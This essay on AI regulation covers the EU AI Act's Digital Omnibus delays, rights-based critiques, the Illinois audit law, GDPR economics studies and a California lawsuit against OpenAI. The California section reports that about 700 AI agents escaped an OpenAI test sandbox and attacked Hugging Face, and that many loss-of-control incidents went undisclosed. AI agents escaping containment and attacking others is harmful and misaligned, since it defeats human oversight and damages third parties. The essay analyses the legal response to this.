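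In its comments on the Commission's proposal, Access Now (2021) argued that no safeguard is enough for some systems, such as software that claims to infer political views from someone's face or walk. The proposal would have required the operator to tell people that they were dealing with such a system, but their not knowing isn't the main source of the harm. "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face," the organisation wrote. Access Now was still prepared to accept a risk-based law with enough bans. In the same document, it called the proposal "a workable framework" if legislators made serious changes, such as adding prohibitions and a way to extend the list later.

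The argument from rights limits the demand for evidence of benefits, which can only matter for systems that rights don't already rule out.

### Weighing rights in European law

EU law allows rights to be balanced against business interests, so the claim that they can't be is wrong if taken literally. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. It also allows limits on rights, including privacy, if those limits are provided for by law, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. A court reviewing an AI law therefore has to weigh rights against business interests to some extent.

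Access Now's best reply would be to give up the literal claim and rely on the Charter's conditions for limiting rights. Under the Charter, no benefit can justify destroying the essence of a right, and Access Now thinks that inferring someone's opinions from their body does that. For other systems, it matters who weighs rights against benefits. A legislature must justify each limit under the Charter, and a court can check its reasons, whereas a company assessing risk starts with a product it wants to sell and asks how to make the risk acceptable. The data protection authorities drew a similar distinction when they accepted risk as a guide to how much compliance work a company must do, but not to whether people have the right.

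That reply works well for facial recognition in public spaces but less well for the hiring program. Everyone agrees that women have a right not to suffer discrimination, but a regulator can't tell from that right alone how many applicants a developer must test, or whether a possible gap of five points is too large. A rights-based law would still need somebody to set those standards.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt that European AI law is about rights at all. They argue that the EU aims to manage risks and keep a union of many states stable, and that the language of rights is partly "rhetorical cover". They base this on European history since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and on a comparison of EU and American law in five areas, including healthcare and employment. They argue that nobody should copy European rules on the assumption that those rules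 put rights first, but they don't claim that the American approach is better.

Mei and Sag's view of the AI Act is close to that of Access Now, which had complained that the Commission treated rights as secondary to innovation. They disagree with Access Now about the GDPR. Mei and Sag may be right about why European governments passed it, but those reasons matter less to the person using it. Someone who makes a company delete their data has exercised a right, even if legislators created that right to stabilise a market.

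### California sues under existing law

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. California already had a law on the most advanced models, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law only requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

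California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older, more general laws when he sued OpenAI in November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

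The case supports the framework's first principle. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, laws that were not written for AI will cover conduct that the new AI law missed. But he sued four months after the attack, and the state must prove its case with evidence that OpenAI largely controls. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. Bonta says it refused to give detailed information about all of them. A duty to document such incidents and hand over the records would have made his job easier. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* recommends documentation requirements partly because they create "legal hooks" for later enforcement.

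The fines may be too small to deter anyone. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

A rule that required approval only before sale would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing and at least one of the models was still unreleased. Drug law covers testing too, since it requires companies to get permission before they test a drug on people. The three groups wanted proof "at each phase", which could include permission for dangerous experiments, but their detailed requirements are mostly about deployment.

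### Illinois requires audits

Four months before California sued, Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models use the most computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

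The three groups distrusted audits most when companies audit themselves or pay a contractor to do it, but they also called for independent audits after deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, has features of both. It forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result, and lets the auditor see unredacted documents. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The groups' complaint that audits overburden small businesses doesn't apply, because the revenue threshold exempts them.

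A bigger weakness is that the developer writes the plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that if a company promised to do four things and did them all, the auditor would confirm it even if the model was still risky to release. TechNet, an industry group, had nearly the opposite worry, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Both objections arise because auditors have no agreed safety standard to apply.

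OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which fits the groups' suspicion that companies favour audits because audits restrict them little, since a bad audit report doesn't block a release. From 2028 a large developer will have to show each year that it followed its own plan, but not that the plan makes its models safe.

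## Whether rules hold back useful AI: the dispute over the EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Less than nine months before the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start, the European Commission proposed to postpone them. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consisted of the AI Omnibus, which would change the AI Act, and the Data Omnibus, which would change the GDPR and other data laws. The Commission said the package would help European companies compete and innovate. EDRi, Access Now and many others replied that weaker rules would not provide the better guidance companies needed or the better enforcement the public needed.

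### The Commission's reasons

The political push came from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises the report's argument that rules pile up, raise compliance costs and keep new companies out of the market.

Another reason, a practical one, was that standards bodies were late with the harmonised standards, the technical specifications a company can follow to show that it complies with the Act. National governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce it. A company that makes exam-marking software, for example, would have had to decide for itself what data was good enough, and might have had to redo the work when the standard came out.

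The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or about one euro for each person in the EU. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand the AI they work with. Delaying the high-risk duties would save €68 million to €204 million. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen put the savings from all twelve omnibus proposals at around €17 billion a year. The AI Act changes make up at most 2.5% of that.

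These figures cover paperwork and training. We can't tell from them whether any company would have used the money to build something. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It did admit that complying with the Act could cost more than its original maximum estimate of €10,000.

### Guidance instead of weaker rules

Shortly before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, 127 organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and several trade unions, signed a joint statement, published by Amnesty International as *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. They feared "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". If the EU wanted to make compliance easier, they wrote, it should give companies and authorities guidance and tools. EDRi made the same argument on the day of the proposal in *Commission’s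 Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) and asked for "strong, consistent enforcement" of the existing laws.

Access Now objected to weakening safeguards just to cut companies' costs, but it does not oppose simplification as such. Its policy analyst Leufer (2025) wrote in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus* that "nobody wants overly complex laws" and that Access Now had long wanted simpler procedures for enforcing people's rights.

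Leufer also made an economic argument. Many responsible developers already spend money testing and documenting their systems. If the law requires everyone to do this, they no longer lose business to competitors who skip it. An employer usually can't see how carefully a developer tested a hiring program, so without a common standard it may choose the cheaper one. But the argument only works if the Act requires things that responsible developers do anyway, because any extra paperwork would raise their costs too.

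Another objection concerned legal certainty. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with Access Now, Amnesty and others, argued that reopening a law before it applies teaches companies to lobby against obligations they dislike. A company that spent money in 2025 to meet the August 2026 deadline got little for it, and may wait next time to see whether the deadline moves.

The Commission and its critics agreed on more than their language suggests. Both complained about missing standards and authorities, which the Commission blamed for the extra burden. They disagreed about what should happen in August 2026 if the standards still weren't ready. EDRi wanted to keep the date and provide the support, but it was probably too late to finish the standards in time, so a delay with a fixed end was reasonable. The Commission had proposed a vaguer delay, with the duties starting some months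 after it declared the standards ready, or on a final date at the latest. EDRi complained about the lack of a clear timeline. The industry lobby group CCIA also wanted fixed dates, which the legislators chose.

### Article 6(3)

Late standards can't explain another of the Commission's proposals, which concerned Article 6(3) of the Act.

Suppose a company sells a program that copies qualifications and dates from CVs into a table for recruiters. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the program would normally be high-risk. Under Article 6(3), however, the company may decide that its program poses no significant risk because it meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The company can then skip the high-risk requirements without prior approval from an authority. A program that profiles people can't use this exception, so software that scores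 applicants would remain high-risk.

The company may be wrong about the risk. If the program leaves out foreign degrees that it can't read, recruiters will overlook good candidates without knowing why. The Act therefore requires the company to write down its assessment and register the program in a public EU database. Leufer recalls that the exception survived the original negotiations only because legislators added the registration requirement.

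The Commission proposed to drop registration. Companies would still have had to keep their written assessment, and authorities could have asked to see it, but the authorities would not have known which companies to ask. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) describes a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the change. EDRi noted that, by the Commission's own estimate, registration costs a company about €100. It warned that without registration, the Act could become a form of self-regulation.

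The innovation-versus-regulation framing fits this case poorly. Hardly anyone would abandon a useful program over €100, and the database entry lets an inspector find the program. Companies may worry more about the attention a public entry attracts, since a complaint or a lawsuit can cost far more. But a complaint may be justified, which is a reason to check the company's judgement.

The EU's data protection authorities and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep registration. By April 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both restored it, and the deal they reached on 7 May kept it but required less information. A company must still name the condition it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. An inspector in Portugal can see that the company considers its CV program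 a narrow procedural task, but has to ask why, and whether the program is sold in Portugal.

### What the legislators passed

EDRi and its allies urged the Parliament to reject the deal, but the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

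Some systems will escape the duties for much longer. Under the text in the Official Journal, a system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies in the meantime. EDRi points out that this rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline. A private employer could buy an untested hiring program in November 2027 and still be using it legally in 2032, but systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

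The legislators rejected part of the Commission's proposal by keeping a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. The duty doesn't require any particular level of understanding, but keeping it reduces the largest saving in the Commission's estimate. On machinery, the legislators went further than the Commission and left most AI in machines to machine safety law. EDRi worries that machinery law deals mainly with physical injuries, whereas AI on a factory floor can also monitor workers and set their pace.

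Legislators also added two bans, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe traces the first to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems built to produce such material and any other system that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, so the makers of ordinary image generators have to take precautions. EDRi agreed that the harms were severe but called the bans rushed, because the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. That procedure would have given legislators more time to get the wording right, but victims would have waited longer for protection.

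Critics on the other side thought the legislators had been too timid. In September 2026 Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only given itself more time. She has a point, because a requirement that is too demanding for companies in 2026 will probably still be too demanding in 2027. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA had wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were ready, whenever that was.

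Companies were also unhappy with the wider omnibus campaign, which covers farming, chemicals and defence as well as technology. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), for which Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, reports that firms called the campaign too slow, too costly and too complicated. Changing a rule also adds compliance costs, since every company has to find out what the new version requires.

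### The Data Omnibus

The Data Omnibus is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. That could have removed GDPR protection from some pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

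But they would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". People could object afterwards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this legal basis shaky. To rely on it, a company must weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it wants, the kind of calculation Access Now rejects. The Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can begin after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October.

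Digital rights groups had liked one part of the Commission's proposal, which would have let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. The member states removed it after Germany and France warned that it could harm the European economy, presumably because many people would refuse tracking. Replacing thousands of pop-ups with one setting would have been a simplification, so removing that option supports the critics' suspicion that "simplification" often means whatever suits existing businesses.

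### Why Europe lags

The Omnibus rests partly on the belief that regulation explains why Europe has so few large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) and blames other causes. Languages and national laws still divide the single market, so a start-up in Lisbon can't expand into Germany as easily as one in Ohio can expand into Texas. Europe's capital markets provide less money for risky companies, its bankruptcy laws are harder on founders who fail, and the United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants.

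The timing supports her argument. Google and Amazon were already giants when the GDPR took effect in 2018, although Europe had older data protection laws. The AI Act's high-risk duties explain even less, because they have never applied. Some businesses also agree with her. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the AI Omnibus a step forward but warned that "simplification alone will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies".

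Bradford's argument is a good answer to anyone who presents deregulation as the cure for Europe's lag, but it can't show that the rules have no cost. Weak capital markets could explain most of the gap while regulation widens it somewhat. To find out how much a law costs, economists have to study the companies it affects.

### What economists have measured

The most worrying study for the critics is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect.

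These counts include apps that hardly anyone used and apps that made money from data the law was meant to protect. But the economists also used a demand model to estimate what the missing apps would have been worth to users, and calculated that the GDPR reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer developers try, some good apps are never made.

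This comes much closer to measuring useful products than a simple count does, and it is strong evidence against the claim that well-made rules don't hold back useful innovation. But the estimate of users' benefit leaves out the value of privacy, so a popular app that secretly sells people's locations counts as a loss when it disappears. The study also relies on comparing the app market before and after the law, and other things may have changed in that time.

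*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares young technology companies in the EU with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison helps rule out worldwide market changes as the cause. However, the study covers only a few months and measures investment rather than products. Investors may have held back only until they understood the new law, or they may have avoided companies whose business was selling personal data.

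A third study examines labour law rather than technology law, but its design better isolates the effect of rules. In France, a company with 50 employees has to comply with many labour rules that don't apply to one with 49. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), found that companies just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The economists measured innovation by patents and estimated that the rules reduced it by a little over 5% across the economy. The rules reduced minor inventions much more than radical ones, so the loss in value is probably smaller than the drop in patents suggests.

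The French result is relevant to the AI Omnibus. The AI Act lets companies with fewer than 250 employees use simpler documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its system is. If AI companies behave like the French ones, the exemption may also discourage some of them from growing past the limit. Raising the limit should help, because fewer companies reach the new one. Giving every company the same duties would remove the limit, but would place a heavier burden on the smallest companies.

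Research on the AI Act itself can't yet settle the question. Niestadt cites Holst and colleagues, who find that some of the transparency requirements may affect innovation, and Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers". Neither group could count any products lost to the high-risk duties, because those duties had not yet taken effect.

The GDPR findings are a poor guide to how much the AI Act's high-risk duties would hold back useful AI, because the GDPR applies to almost any app that handles personal data, while the high-risk duties cover a much shorter list of uses. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, and the duties also cover AI in products such as medical devices. Coding assistants and programs that prove theorems aren't on the list. Most of what people admire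 about recent AI could therefore appear in Europe whether the high-risk duties were strict or lenient. The most likely serious loss is in medicine, where a delay to a program that finds tumours could lead to deaths.

After December 2027, economists could compare new hiring and exam-marking programs in the EU with similar programs in the United States, and with European software that the duties don't cover. They would have to check how well the programs work as well as how many there are. They would also have to allow for the exemption for systems already on the market, which gives companies a reason to release products in late 2027 instead of 2028. A count that ignored this would show a boom followed by a collapse, even if the duties hadn't stopped any products from being released.
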